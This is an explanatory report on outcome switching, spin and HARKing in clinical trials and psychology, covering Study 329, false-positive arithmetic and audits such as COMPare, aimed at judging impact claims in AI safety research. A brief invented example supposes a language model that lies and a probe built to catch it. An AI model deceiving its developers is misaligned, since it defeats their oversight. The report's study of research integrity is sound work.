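# Outcome switching and spin in biomedical and social science, and what they predict about impact claims in AI safety research

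## What are outcome switching and spin?

Outcome switching and spin can make a study look more successful than it was. Researchers switch outcomes when they report different measures of success from the ones they named in advance and do not disclose the change. They spin a result when they describe it more favourably than the data warrant, whether or not they mean to mislead. Medical researchers have studied both for more than two decades, mostly by comparing published articles with the plans that preceded them, and social scientists have adopted the method. The comparison is harder to make in AI safety research, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, because researchers seldom record, before they have results, how they expect a project to reduce risk.

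### Study 329

Most of the terms are easiest to learn from an example. Study 329 was a clinical trial of paroxetine, an antidepressant sold as Paxil and Seroxat, in teenagers with major depression. The drug's maker, SmithKline Beecham (GlaxoSmithKline, or GSK, after a merger in 2000), paid for it. Between 1994 and 1997, psychiatrists at 12 centres in the United States and Canada enrolled 275 patients aged 12 to 18. A computer-generated list randomly assigned each patient to eight weeks of paroxetine, imipramine (an older antidepressant) or placebo (a matching capsule with no drug in it). The trial was double blind, so neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking what.

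A trial's protocol is the plan that the investigators write before the trial starts. It lists the outcomes, which are the quantities they will measure to judge whether the treatment works. One or two of these are usually primary, meaning that the verdict depends on them, and the rest are secondary. For Study 329 the company chose two primary outcomes, both based on the Hamilton Rating Scale for Depression (HAM-D), which a clinician scores and on which higher scores mean more severe symptoms. One was the average change in score over the eight weeks. The other was the proportion of patients who responded, meaning that they finished on 8 points or fewer or that their score fell by at least half. The six secondary outcomes included the clinician's general rating of improvement, a questionnaire on self-esteem, and relapse in the months that followed. The company also specified that the drug would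 have to beat placebo by 4 points on the HAM-D for the difference to matter to patients.

Investigators calculate a P value to judge whether a difference between two groups could easily be luck. It is the probability of a difference at least that large if the drug did nothing. By convention, a P value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant. A null result is one in which the main test does not reach statistical significance. This means the trial failed to show that the drug works, but it does not prove that the drug is useless.

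In Study 329, paroxetine did not differ significantly from placebo on either primary outcome or on any of the six secondary outcomes. Keller, Ryan and colleagues (2001), in *Efficacy of Paroxetine in the Treatment of Adolescent Major Depression*, nonetheless concluded that paroxetine was "generally well tolerated and effective for major depression in adolescents". How they reached this conclusion became clear only after a law firm suing GSK hired the psychiatrist Jon Jureidini to review about 10,000 pages of company documents. Jureidini, McHenry and Mansfield (2008), in *Clinical trials and drug promotion*, used the documents that were public to reconstruct the article's history. The table compares the protocol's outcomes with those in the article's main table of results, and gives Jureidini and colleagues' P values for paroxetine against placebo. The K-SADS-L is a structured psychiatric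 interview, and the CGI is the clinician's general rating.

| Outcome | In the protocol | In the article's main results table | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in total HAM-D score | Primary | Yes | 0.13 |
| Response (HAM-D of 8 or less, or a fall of at least half) | Primary | Yes | 0.11 |
| K-SADS-L depression scale | Secondary | Yes | 0.07 |
| Mean CGI score | Secondary | Yes | 0.09 |
| Autonomous functioning checklist | Secondary | No | 0.15 |
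| Self-perception profile | Secondary | No | 0.54 |
| Sickness impact scale | Secondary | No | 0.46 |
| Relapse | Secondary | No | 0.24 |
| HAM-D of 8 or less | No | Yes | 0.02 |
| HAM-D depressed mood item | No | Yes | 0.001 |
| K-SADS-L depressed mood item | No | Yes | 0.05 |
| CGI of 1 or 2 ("very much" or "much" improved) | No | Yes | 0.02 |

The main table leaves out four null outcomes and adds four significant ones. Keller and colleagues do mention in their abstract that neither drug beat placebo on the measures that parents and patients filled in, which covers three of the four omitted outcomes, but they did not publish the relapse result. Jureidini and colleagues counted at least 19 outcomes that the company tested beyond the protocol's eight, so the four significant results came from at least 27 tested outcomes.

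One of the added outcomes, a HAM-D score of 8 or less, was half of the protocol's definition of response. A patient who went from 24 points to 12 also counted as a responder, despite not getting down to 8. Early drafts of the article called the stricter measure "remission", and a reviewer at *JAMA*, which rejected the paper in 1999, noted that the two definitions overlapped. Later drafts dropped the name. The published text lists response, "i.e., primary outcome measure", among the four measures on which paroxetine beat placebo, but then gives the figures for scores of 8 or less, which were 63.3% of patients on paroxetine and 46% on placebo. The P value for response as the protocol defined it, 0.11, appears in the results table. Jureidini and colleagues point out that as late as 2007, reviewers of the literature were still crediting the trial with a significant effect on one of its two primary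 outcomes.

It is hard to establish whether the investigators chose the new outcomes before or after they saw the data. Keller and colleagues wrote that they had declared the extra depression measures "a priori", and the company mentioned in its internal report an analysis plan from about two months before the unblinding in October 1997, when it learned which patients had taken which treatment. Nobody outside the company has seen that plan. Jureidini and colleagues accept that two of the four new outcomes were on the list before the analysis. But the earliest document they could find for the K-SADS-L mood item dates from November 1998, more than a year after the unblinding. A senior company scientist who co-wrote the article later explained that the analysis had shown "a strong statistical trend and we were looking for corroborative evidence".

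*Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed the individual patients' data as the protocol prescribed. It was done under an initiative that invites outside researchers to republish misreported trials when the sponsor declines to. HAM-D scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on placebo. The gap between paroxetine and placebo was 1.6 points, well short of the 4 that the company had called meaningful. The P value was 0.20, higher than the 0.13 in the table because it comes from a test of all three groups together, which the protocol required before any comparison of pairs. The reanalysis also found more suicidal thinking and behaviour on paroxetine. The company had coded such events as "emotional lability". Jureidini and colleagues counted at least eight teenagers on paroxetine in the company's own final report who had harmed themselves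 or reported new suicidal ideas, compared with one on placebo.

The critics also declared interests of their own. David Healy, who co-wrote the reanalysis, had testified for plaintiffs in paroxetine cases, and Jureidini had taken payment from the law firm. These interests matter less for the efficacy results, because Le Noury and colleagues found no discrepancy between their own efficacy analyses and the company's internal report. The company already had the right numbers, and the dispute is about which of them went into the article and how they were labeled.

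GSK has said that the article "accurately reflects the honestly-held views of the clinical investigator authors" and is not false, fraudulent or misleading. In 2012 the company agreed to pay $3 billion to settle civil and criminal charges, some of which concerned its promotion of paroxetine for adolescents and its role in preparing the article. Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025) reports that other publications had cited the article 451 times when the journal finally attached a warning to it in September 2025. Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026) reports that a judge dismissed a suit to force a retraction in March 2026 because the plaintiff lacked standing, and that the journal's review was still open.

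### Telling the terms apart

Outcome switching is reporting outcomes that differ from those named in advance, without saying so. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) describes its usual forms: investigators drop a primary outcome, demote it, promote a secondary one in its place, introduce a new one, or change when they measure an outcome. It also lists changes to the criteria for an outcome that keeps the same name, such as a different threshold for counting someone as a responder. Study 329's handling of response comes close to this.

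"Discrepancy" is a broader term for any difference auditors find between a study's plan and its published article, whatever the reason for it and whether or not the authors disclosed it. Broad surveys find discrepancies in about a third of trials, but Prieto and colleagues note that a discrepancy does not establish bias. Establishing bias requires knowing when the investigators made the change, why they made it, whether they disclosed it, and how it relates to the results.

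HARKing, short for hypothesising after the results are known, changes the question a study claims to have asked, whereas outcome switching changes the measures used to answer it. Suppose that paroxetine had seemed to help only the youngest patients in Study 329, and that the article had then presented the trial as designed to test the drug in early adolescence. Every outcome could match the protocol and the article would still be HARKing, because the hypothesis came from the data that appear to confirm it. Looking for such patterns is respectable as long as the authors disclose it. Le Noury and colleagues would likewise accept outcomes from outside the protocol as exploratory findings, which can suggest further study but do not belong in the main analysis.

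Spin concerns how authors describe a result, and it can occur without outcome switching. If Keller and colleagues had put both null primary outcomes at the top of their abstract and then concluded that paroxetine was effective, that would have been spin. Spin can also occur outside the article. In August 2001, GSK's product managers told the Paxil sales force in a memorandum that the trial had demonstrated "REMARKABLE Efficacy and Safety", and they mentioned only positive outcomes.

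None of these terms means fraud. Fraud involves inventing or falsifying data, or otherwise intending to deceive, so establishing it takes evidence of what people knew and meant. A switched outcome can be established from two documents and a date. In a 2003 reply to critics, Keller and colleagues indicated that they believed in the drug and considered the poor HAM-D results a false negative caused by choosing the wrong scale. Jureidini and colleagues accept that such a belief, if sincere, might explain the search for better outcomes, but they do not think it explains the merging of response with remission.

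Non-publication is a different problem, because the whole study is missing and there is no article to mislead readers. Non-publication and misreporting can both affect the same drug. Study 329 was one of several trials of paroxetine in young people and the first to have its results published. New York's attorney general sued GSK in 2004, and *Sharing Individual Participant Data within the Context of the Trial Reporting System* summarises the complaint as covering both the suppression and the misreporting of trial data.

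Investigators sometimes disclose a change of plan, since trials run for years and meet obstacles. Recruitment for Study 329 was slow, so partway through the researchers checked, without breaking the blind, how much the HAM-D scores varied. The scores varied less than they had assumed, and they lowered their recruitment target to 275, reasoning that the trial would keep its statistical power. They recorded this as an amendment to the protocol, where readers can judge the reasoning.

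A declared change also counts as correct reporting under CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), the main reporting standard for trials, which hundreds of medical journals endorse. Under the 2010 version, authors should define the primary and secondary outcomes they specified in advance and report "any changes to trial outcomes after the trial commenced, with reasons". Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) applied this rule in *COMPare*, their audit of trials in five leading journals. They marked a new outcome as correctly reported if the trial's researchers had openly declared it, without judging whether the reason was a good one. They followed the same rule when, late in the project, they added two outcomes that were not in their own protocol, one of them to make their figures comparable with an earlier review, and told the reader they had done so.

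### Registers and advance plans

Readers can detect outcome switching only if they can compare a paper with the trial's original plan. In 2001, readers of the Study 329 paper had no access to the protocol, and the relevant documents came out only through a lawsuit. Governments and research bodies set up trial registers to deal with selective reporting. A register is a public database in which investigators enter a trial's design and outcomes at the outset. Each entry is dated, and the larger registers let anyone see earlier versions. Registration doesn't prevent investigators from switching outcomes, but it lets outsiders find out. Registers existed before 2005, but many investigators ignored them. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which includes editors of several of the most prominent journals, then decided that its members would consider trials that began enrolling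 from July 2005 only if they had been registered before the first patient joined. Laws in the United States and elsewhere now also require registration for many trials.

Social scientists call the same practice preregistration. They deposit a dated, public plan for a study before collecting the data. In a registered report, before anyone knows the results, a journal also sends the plan out for peer review and commits to publishing the article.

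### From outcomes to impact claims

This report considers what the evidence on trials might predict about impact claims, which are statements about how a piece of research will bring, or has brought, some benefit outside the study itself. An impact route is the chain of steps by which the research is supposed to bring that benefit.

In an invented example, an AI safety team builds a probe, a small program that reads a language model's internal activity to detect when the model is lying. The team justifies the work with an impact claim, that developers will run the probe on their models and catch a deceptive one before it does damage. The probe does well on the questions the team trained it on but fails on new ones. In the introduction to the published paper, the team writes that the purpose of the project was to help regulators write better standards for auditing AI systems.

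The sentence about regulators is an unregistered impact claim if the team left no dated record of its reasons from before the results. It is also impact rationalization if the team thought of regulators only after the probe had failed. Impact rationalization means supplying or replacing an impact route after the fact and presenting it as the reason the work was done. The team could instead have written that it set out to build a lie detector, that the detector did not work, and that the results might still be useful to regulators. That would be equivalent to declaring a change of outcome, and nobody could object to it. If the team had regulators in mind from the start but never wrote it down, the introduction would read the same, so a reader could not tell from the paper alone which had happened.

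## Why does choosing the outcome after seeing the results mislead?

The four outcomes that Keller and colleagues added to Study 329 did favour paroxetine in the company's own data. Even if the figures are accurate, it matters when the researchers decided to report them. A P value below 0.05 is reassuring only if there was one opportunity to get it by chance, and a researcher who picks the outcome after seeing the results has had several.

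### The chance of a false positive

Suppose that a treatment does nothing, and that investigators test it on one outcome with the usual threshold of 0.05. They have a 5% chance of a false positive, which is a significant result where there is no effect. Statisticians write the threshold as α (alpha), so the chance of avoiding a false positive is 1 − α, or 95%. Now suppose the investigators test K outcomes, and that these are independent, meaning that a fluke on one makes a fluke on another no more likely. The chances then multiply, and the chance of no false positive at all is (1 − α)^K. The chance of at least one is whatever remains:

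1 − (1 − α)^K

For ten outcomes, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. It is 14% for three outcomes and 64% for twenty. For the 27 or more outcomes that the company tested in Study 329, the formula gives about 75% or more.

That last figure is too high, because the outcomes in a real trial are usually correlated. If the paroxetine group had happened to contain more teenagers who were about to recover anyway, it would have improved on every depression scale at once. Correlation concentrates false positives in fewer trials without changing their average number, which for ten outcomes is 10 × 0.05, or one for every two trials of a useless treatment. If the ten outcomes were copies of one another, 5% of these trials would have ten false positives and the other 95% would have none, so searching all ten would not raise the chance of finding a false positive above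 5%. When outcomes tend to rise and fall together, the chance lies between 5% and the formula's answer.

### What a positive result is worth

The 40% is the chance of a positive result if the treatment is useless. Journal readers want to know the chance that the treatment works given a positive result, which also depends on what share of tested treatments work.

Suppose 20% of 1,000 treatments work, and each of these affects only one outcome. Suppose first that investigators know which outcome each treatment would affect if it worked, and choose in advance to test only that one. Their trials have a power of 0.8, meaning they detect a real effect 80% of the time, and use a 5% significance level. Of the 200 treatments that work, 200 × 0.8 = 160 give a positive result. Of the 800 that don't, 800 × 0.05 = 40 give a positive result by chance. So 160 of the 200 positive results, or 80%, are correct.

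If the investigators measure ten independent outcomes and report whichever is significant, 321 of the 800 useless treatments will have a positive result by chance (800 × 0.401, where 0.401 is 1 − 0.95^10). A treatment that works has no positive result only if the test misses the real effect (a chance of 0.2) and none of the other nine outcomes is significant by chance (0.95^9, or 0.63). The probability of both is 0.126, so 87.4% of the 200 treatments that work, or 175, have a positive result. The treatment therefore works in 175 of the 496 trials with a positive result, or 35%.

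| | Number | Positive on the fixed outcome | Positive on at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatments that work | 200 | 160 | 175 |
| Treatments that do not | 800 | 40 | 321 |
| Share of positive results that are right | | 80% | 35% |

A reader who assumes that the investigators fixed the outcome in advance will be 80% confident in a positive result when 35% is warranted. Even 35% is too high for the reported outcome, because it counts a result as right if the treatment affects any outcome, and some of those 175 trials report a fluke on one outcome for a treatment that works on another. If investigators choose at random among their significant outcomes, the treatment affects the reported outcome in only about 26% of the positive trials.

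The example assumes that only 20% of treatments work and that the investigators know which outcome to test, and its results depend heavily on both assumptions. If 80% of treatments worked, a positive result from searching ten outcomes would still be right about 90% of the time, so searching does the most damage in fields where most ideas fail. If the investigators had to pick one of the ten outcomes blindly and stick to it, their positive results would be right only 38% of the time, and they would detect just 25 of the 200 treatments that work. Fixing an outcome in advance helps because it commits investigators to their best judgement, so it does little for those who have no basis for choosing.

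### Simulations and a demonstration

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, estimated these chances by simulation, which makes it easy to account for correlated outcomes. They drew 15,000 random samples, each with two groups of 20 people and no real difference between the groups. In each sample they tested two outcomes, correlated at 0.5, and the average of the two. At least one of the three tests was significant in 9.5% of samples, nearly double the 5% expected from a single test.

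They simulated other liberties too. Adding ten people per group when the first test was not significant, and then testing again, gave a false-positive rate of 7.7%. Choosing whether and how to adjust for gender gave 11.7%, and running three versions of the treatment with the option to drop one gave 12.6%. A researcher who took all four liberties would find something significant 60.7% of the time.

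The 60.7% figure became famous and has drawn an objection. Replication Index's *False False Positive Psychology* (2021) argues that combining four such practices in every study is massive flexibility, closer to fraud than to ordinary looseness, and that treating it as slight encourages people to believe that many published findings are false. The objection is fair for the 60.7%, which assumes a researcher who uses all four practices in every study and doesn't show how many researchers do so. It doesn't apply to the 9.5%, which requires only a second outcome.

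Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023), in *Big little lies*, simulated selective reporting of three, five and ten outcomes at correlations of 0, 0.3 and 0.8, with between 30 and 300 people in each group. The false-positive rate reached roughly 40% for ten uncorrelated outcomes, as the formula predicts, and fell with fewer outcomes or stronger correlation. Larger samples did not lower it, because the P value already takes sample size into account. A single test passes 5% of useless treatments however large the trial is. But in a large trial the spurious effect will be small, and a reader who looks at its size as well as its P value may notice that it is too small to matter.

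Stefan and Schönbrodt also simulated a researcher who can leave a continuous predictor as it is or split it into groups in one of three ways, and who keeps whichever version is significant. This raised the false-positive rate by about five percentage points. Investigators have a similar freedom when they choose what score counts as a response or a remission.

To show how this looks in print, Simmons and colleagues ran a real experiment on an impossible hypothesis, that listening to a song can make people younger, and reported it using only accurate numbers. They wrote that 20 undergraduates had listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental that came free with Windows 7, and had then given their birth dates. After adjustment for their fathers' ages, the Beatles listeners were nearly a year and a half younger than the others (P = 0.040).

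Then they published the full version. They had tested 34 students and dropped a third group, who heard a children's song. They had checked the results after roughly every ten participants, without deciding beforehand when to stop. They had also asked ten further questions, including how old the students felt, and the Beatles listeners reported feeling older, though not significantly. Without the adjustment for fathers' ages, the P value for the difference in real age was 0.33.

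### One analysis can be enough

Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that running only one analysis is no defence against this kind of criticism if the data influenced the choice of analysis. Researchers often use this defence.

An investigator plots ten outcomes, sees that the gap between treatment and placebo is widest for sleep, and tests only sleep. She has run one test, but she would have tested appetite if that gap had been widest, so her chance of a false positive is roughly the same as if she had run all ten tests and reported the best. Gelman and Loken write y for the data and φ for the choices that define an analysis, such as which outcome to use and whom to exclude. The P value is valid when a researcher settles φ beforehand and computes T(y; φ), but not when she lets the data guide those choices and computes T(y; φ(y)). They think most researchers do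 the second, and that few deliberately try test after test.

Each of these choices can be sensible. One of their examples is a published study relating men's arm circumference, as a stand-in for strength, to their views on redistributing wealth. Among the American participants, the predicted pattern was not significant on the full attitude scale. Two items correlated poorly with the rest, and the researchers thought these might sound odd to Americans. The pattern became significant when they dropped those items. They explained this in the supplementary material, and their reasoning may well be right, but nobody can know whether they would have dropped the items if the full scale had given a significant result.

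Gelman and Loken also relay the observation that a researcher with several reasonable measures may infer, perhaps correctly, that the one with the significant result is the least noisy, and then wrongly draw conclusions from that measure alone. Keller and colleagues later defended Study 329 in much the same way, arguing that the Hamilton scale had been the wrong choice. They might have been right about the scale, but the results that persuaded them could not also serve as an independent test of the drug.

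Gelman and Loken admit that it sounds paradoxical to criticise researchers for what they would have done with data they never had. They argue that anyone who uses a P value has already accepted the principle, because a P value is a statement about other data that might have turned up. A harder problem is that nobody can observe the analyses a researcher would have run, so outsiders cannot work out K and correct for it. Gelman and Loken also accept that choosing an analysis after seeing the data misleads less when effects are large and measurements are precise.

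### Kerr and Rubin on HARKing

Changing the hypothesis after seeing the results raises similar worries. *HARKing* (Kerr, 1998) coined the term for this practice and argued against it. *The Costs of HARKing* (Rubin, 2022) disputes twelve harms that Kerr attributed to it.

Hypothesizing after the results are known (HARKing) does its most serious harm to evidence. Kerr argued that if the result was a false positive, the researcher builds a theory to explain "an illusory effect", and readers are less wary than they would be if they knew the theory came second. A hypothesis written to fit a result also could not have failed the test. And a researcher who swaps hypotheses usually doesn't report the original one, so nobody else learns that it failed. Kerr nonetheless conceded that it was an open question whether HARKing does more harm than good.

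Rubin replies that readers can judge a hypothesis without knowing when someone thought of it. In his hypothetical experiment, some students eat an apple every day for a week and others eat none. The researcher measures a variety of outcomes and finds that the apple eaters are in a better mood. She searches the literature, learns that vitamin C is supposed to improve mood and that apples contain plenty of it, and presents "eating apples improves mood" as her hypothesis. Readers can check the argument about vitamin C, decide how plausible it makes the hypothesis without the new result, and then use the result to update that estimate. They would count the result twice only if they had also used it to set the starting estimate. Rubin had been stricter in an earlier article, where he held that researchers should never construct a hypothesis from their own results and hide that they had done so.

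The arithmetic of the ten outcomes supports Rubin up to a point. The chance of a significant result for mood is 0.8 if apples improve mood and 0.05 if they don't, so the result is 16 times as likely if the hypothesis is true. That ratio stays the same however many other outcomes the researcher measured. So a reader who had good independent grounds to give the hypothesis a 20% chance should now give it 80%, regardless of when the researcher thought of it. But if the 20% is spread evenly over the ten outcomes, the hypothesis about mood starts at 2%, and the same result raises it only to about 25%.

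The dispute therefore depends on whether readers can tell a 20% hypothesis from a 2% one, and where they can't, Kerr is right. The researcher looked for an argument about mood because mood had shown an effect. If concentration had shown one instead, she might have found an equally good argument for that, and the same could be true of an impact route chosen after the results. Rubin answers that flexible theorising tends to be poor, and that readers can recognise this and mark it down. Some of it is poor, but a reader who doesn't know that the study also measured concentration has no reason to ask whether the argument would have worked for that too. That reader also can't count unreported null results against the theory, such as finding no increase in the students' energy when the theory implies that vitamin C should have raised it.

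Rubin agrees that hiding relevant hypotheses biases conclusions, and he relies on reviewers and public data to expose what authors leave out. His example of harmless HARKing is an "honest hunter", a researcher who conceals when the hypothesis arose but discloses every test and tightens the significance threshold to account for them. Rubin's own evidence suggests that such researchers may be uncommon. To check Kerr's concern that HARKing encourages other bad practices, he reanalysed a survey of 217 doctoral candidates and postdocs in psychology in Germany. Presenting unexpected findings as predicted had almost no correlation with falsifying data, which counts against Kerr. Its strongest correlation, 0.35, was with failing to report all of a study's outcomes, and Rubin's defence depends on full reporting.

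Rubin (2023), in *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated*, also argues that the false-positive rate for a claim about mood alone is 5%, however many other outcomes the researcher tested. The 40% is the rate for a different claim, that apples improve at least one of the ten outcomes. Rubin (2026), in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*, contrasts this with the view of the philosopher Deborah Mayo, for whom the relevant rate is that of the whole procedure the researcher followed, including unreported tests. The disagreement is largely about which number to call the false-positive rate. On either view, 321 of the 800 useless treatments in the worked example end up with a publishable positive result, and Rubin agrees that hiding null results can bias what people conclude. He also points out that nobody can calculate what share of positive results in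 real science are false, because nobody knows how many hypotheses are true, so the 35% is not an estimate for any actual field.

### When a late change does no harm

Investigators can safely change an outcome before anyone has seen results by treatment group. Their choice can't depend on chance differences they haven't seen, so the false-positive rate stays at 5%. The change to Study 329's recruitment target was safe for this reason. Any outcome listed in the company's unseen analysis plan would also be safe, if the plan really predates the unblinding.

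After the unblinding, the best remedy is to collect new data. Suppose the investigators in the worked example repeated each of their 496 positive trials with the positive outcome fixed in advance, choosing one at random if a trial had several. Only 5% of the false positives would come out positive again, and the treatment would really affect the reported outcome in about 85% of the trials that came out positive twice. Simmons and colleagues recommend replicating exploratory findings, but they insist that the replication be exact. If the second study uses a somewhat different design and measure, the researchers can choose again, as Simmons and colleagues did on purpose in their experiments with songs.

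Reporting every outcome also works, because readers can then see how many chances there were for a false positive and adjust for them. The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of outcomes, so with ten outcomes each has to reach 0.005. In the worked example, positive results would then be right about 73% of the time, but each test would detect a real effect only about half the time instead of 80%. Simmons and colleagues reject such corrections as a general solution because nobody can count all the small decisions that go into an analysis. That objection is weaker for a list of ten named outcomes, which can be counted.

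Disclosure alone does less, because it doesn't make the evidence any stronger. *Harking, Sharking, and Tharking* (Hollenbeck and Wright, 2017) argues that researchers are never justified in secretly presenting a hypothesis they formed after seeing the results as one they formed before, but that openly exploring the data in a paper's discussion section is useful to science. Disclosure lets readers know to treat the finding as a lead, but they still need to know how many other outcomes the researchers looked at. Simmons and colleagues would therefore require authors to list every variable they collected, and they suggest starting the list with the word "only". An author who then leaves out an inconvenient outcome has made a false statement, which is riskier than saying nothing.

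## How often do clinical trials switch outcomes, and in which direction?

Auditors have compared plans with published articles for several thousand trials. About a third of trials differ from their plans on a primary outcome, and at least half differ on a secondary one. When auditors have looked for an explanation in the article, they have usually found none. They know much less about how often the changes favour the treatment, because the results needed to judge this are often missing.

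### How an audit works

For each trial in COMPare, Goldacre and colleagues first looked for a protocol dated before the trial began, or a later protocol with a log of changes that revealed the original outcomes. If neither existed, they used the trial's registry entry. Investigators can edit these entries at any time, so the team used the last archived version from before the start date.

The researcher copied every planned outcome onto a sheet, then read the whole report and its appendices to find each one, even if it was worded differently. The researcher also noted any reported outcome that was not in the plan. A second researcher checked the sheet, and then a senior academic repeated the work in a meeting. If an outcome still seemed to be missing, the team searched the report for key terms and went through every table of results. Each trial took one to seven hours.

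Most auditors classify changes to primary outcomes using Chan and colleagues' 2004 scheme, which covers omissions, additions, demotions, promotions and changed time points. A single trial can show several of these changes. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (TARG Meta-Research Group and Collaborators, 2023) describes a trial of ultrasound surgery for tremor. The investigators registered the severity of complications as the primary outcome and tremor over up to 12 months as a secondary outcome. In the article, the primary outcome was the change in hand tremor after three months. An auditor would record an omission, a promotion and a changed time point.

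An audit's results depend partly on whether it compares published outcomes with the protocol or the registry entry. Protocols are usually more thorough, and investigators are more likely to keep them up to date, but often publish them only with the results. Goldacre and colleagues found a public pre-trial protocol for just 29 of their 67 trials and used the registry for the rest. Some of the discrepancies in any audit that uses the registry will come from investigators who changed the protocol before the trial started and forgot to update the registry.

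### The first audits and the reviews

Chan and colleagues had no registries to work from, so they compared articles with trial protocols. *A systematic review of comparisons between protocols or registrations and full reports* (2018) gives their main result, which is that trial authors had changed, omitted or introduced at least one primary outcome in 51 of 82 trials (62%). In a second audit, from the same year as the first, the team looked at government-funded trials and found that 42 of 48 articles left out at least one measure of whether the treatment worked.

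After journals began to require registration in 2005, auditors could check articles against public records. In 2009 Mathieu and colleagues audited 147 adequately registered trials in cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology, all from high-impact journals. The primary outcome in the article differed from the registered one in 46 of them (31%). *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials* (Jones, Keil and colleagues, 2015) breaks these differences down by type. Researchers had introduced a new primary outcome in 22 trials, omitted a registered one in 15, promoted an outcome to primary in eight, demoted one from primary in six and changed the timing in four.

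Jones and colleagues collected 27 such audits, covering a median of 65 trials each. The median audit found a primary-outcome discrepancy in 31% of its trials, the same as Mathieu's figure, but the middle half of the audits ranged from 17% to 45%. One found no discrepancies in 66 trials, and another found them in 23 of 25. Jones and colleagues judged most of the audits to be at moderate or high risk of bias and thought their results too different to average.

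The TARG group reviewed 89 audits, of which 70 covered primary outcomes in 6,314 studies and 22 covered secondary outcomes in 1,436. It averaged the audits' results using a statistical model that allows the true rate to differ between audits. The table gives the 95% confidence intervals for the share of studies with each kind of discrepancy.

| Discrepancy | Share of studies |
|---|---|
| Any primary outcome | 29–37% |
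| Primary outcome omitted | 6–12% |
| Primary outcome added | 7–11% |
| Primary outcome demoted | 6–10% |
| Secondary outcome promoted | 4–6% |
| Any secondary outcome | 50–75% |
| Secondary outcome omitted | 16–35% |
| Secondary outcome added | 19–43% |
| Time of measurement changed | 6–16% |

The interval of 29% to 37% is for the average across audits, and it is narrow because there were many audits. It is a poor guide to any particular field. The TARG group also calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the result of another similar audit would probably fall. That interval was 10% to 68%, and for secondary outcomes it was 13% to 95%.

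The TARG group set out to estimate how often researchers depart from a prospective plan without saying so, but could only estimate how often discrepancies occur. In 57 of the 89 audits, the auditors did not report how many studies disclosed their changes, and in 35 they did not report which version of the registry entry they used. Many audits also mixed trials registered in advance with trials registered after they had started. So the figure of a third includes changes that investigators explained properly and changes they made for good reasons before seeing any data. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guidance that accompanies the current reporting standard, recommends that authors report when they made a change as well as why, because the timing can affect the risk of bias.

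In the 21 audits that provided usable data, only 4% to 19% of studies with an outcome discrepancy disclosed one. An undisclosed change may have a legitimate reason, but readers can't check whether it does.

### COMPare's count of every outcome

Goldacre and colleagues checked primary and secondary outcomes equally thoroughly in all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. The trial teams correctly reported 76% of the 97 primary outcomes in their plans and 55% of the 818 secondary outcomes. They also reported 365 new outcomes without saying that they were new, an average of 5.4 per trial.

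| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correct | Secondary outcomes correct | Undeclared new outcomes per trial | New outcomes declared as new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 31% | 6.4 | 5.9% |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 72% | 8.3 | 0% |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 70% | 4.1 | 39.1% |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 65% | 8.0 | 9.4% |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 47% | 2.9 | 3.1% |
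| All | 67 | 76% | 55% | 5.4 | 13.7% |

Fifty-eight trials (87%) had at least one discrepancy that broke the CONSORT rules, and the team wrote to the journals about each of them. The 87% includes discrepancies in any outcome, not only primary ones. Only 23 of the 756 discrepancies involved planned primary outcomes, of which authors left out 19 and reported four as secondary. Thirteen trials (19%) were missing at least one planned primary outcome. Nearly all the other discrepancies were missing secondary outcomes or undeclared new ones, in roughly equal numbers.

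A missing secondary outcome is often less serious than a missing primary one. Trials in the *New England Journal of Medicine* had an average of 18 planned secondary outcomes each, and authors sometimes save a few for a later article. Undeclared additions are harder to excuse, because a declaration takes one sentence. Authors declared about 58 of 423 new outcomes as new (13.7%), and more than half of those 58 were in *JAMA*. In the other four journals, articles almost never disclosed that an outcome was not in the plan.

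The differences between journals are less reliable than the totals. The *BMJ*'s 25%, for example, comes from four primary outcomes in three trials. The coding appears to be sound. Goldacre and colleagues put every sheet online and learned of two errors among the 756 discrepancies. Others may have gone unnoticed, but the trials' authors and the journals' editors could dispute the coding and had the strongest reasons to check it.

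### Later audits

Audits since then have mostly found rates between about a fifth and a half. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) randomly sampled articles from 2011 to 2015 without restricting disease or journal, so its result is one of the more representative. Of 389 trials with a clear primary outcome registered before the trial ended, 130 (33%) had changed one. Half of those 130 had omitted a registered primary outcome or no longer labelled it as primary.

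The rate was higher in COVID-19 trials. *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* (Kapp, Esmail and colleagues, 2022) found that the registered and reported primary outcomes did not match in 104 (49%) of the 212 drug trials where both could be identified. Investigators had replaced the primary outcome in 39 trials, for example by registering the time until patients improved and then reporting their clinical status. In another 21 they kept the outcome but changed how they expressed it or when they measured it, for example on day 15 instead of day 7. Some of these changes are understandable, because doctors were still learning how the disease developed when the trials began. But investigators mentioned the change in only 16 of the 104 trials. Peer review did not help much. Kapp and colleagues compared the preprint and journal versions of 69 trials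 and found the same switches in both, and only one team had added a justification.

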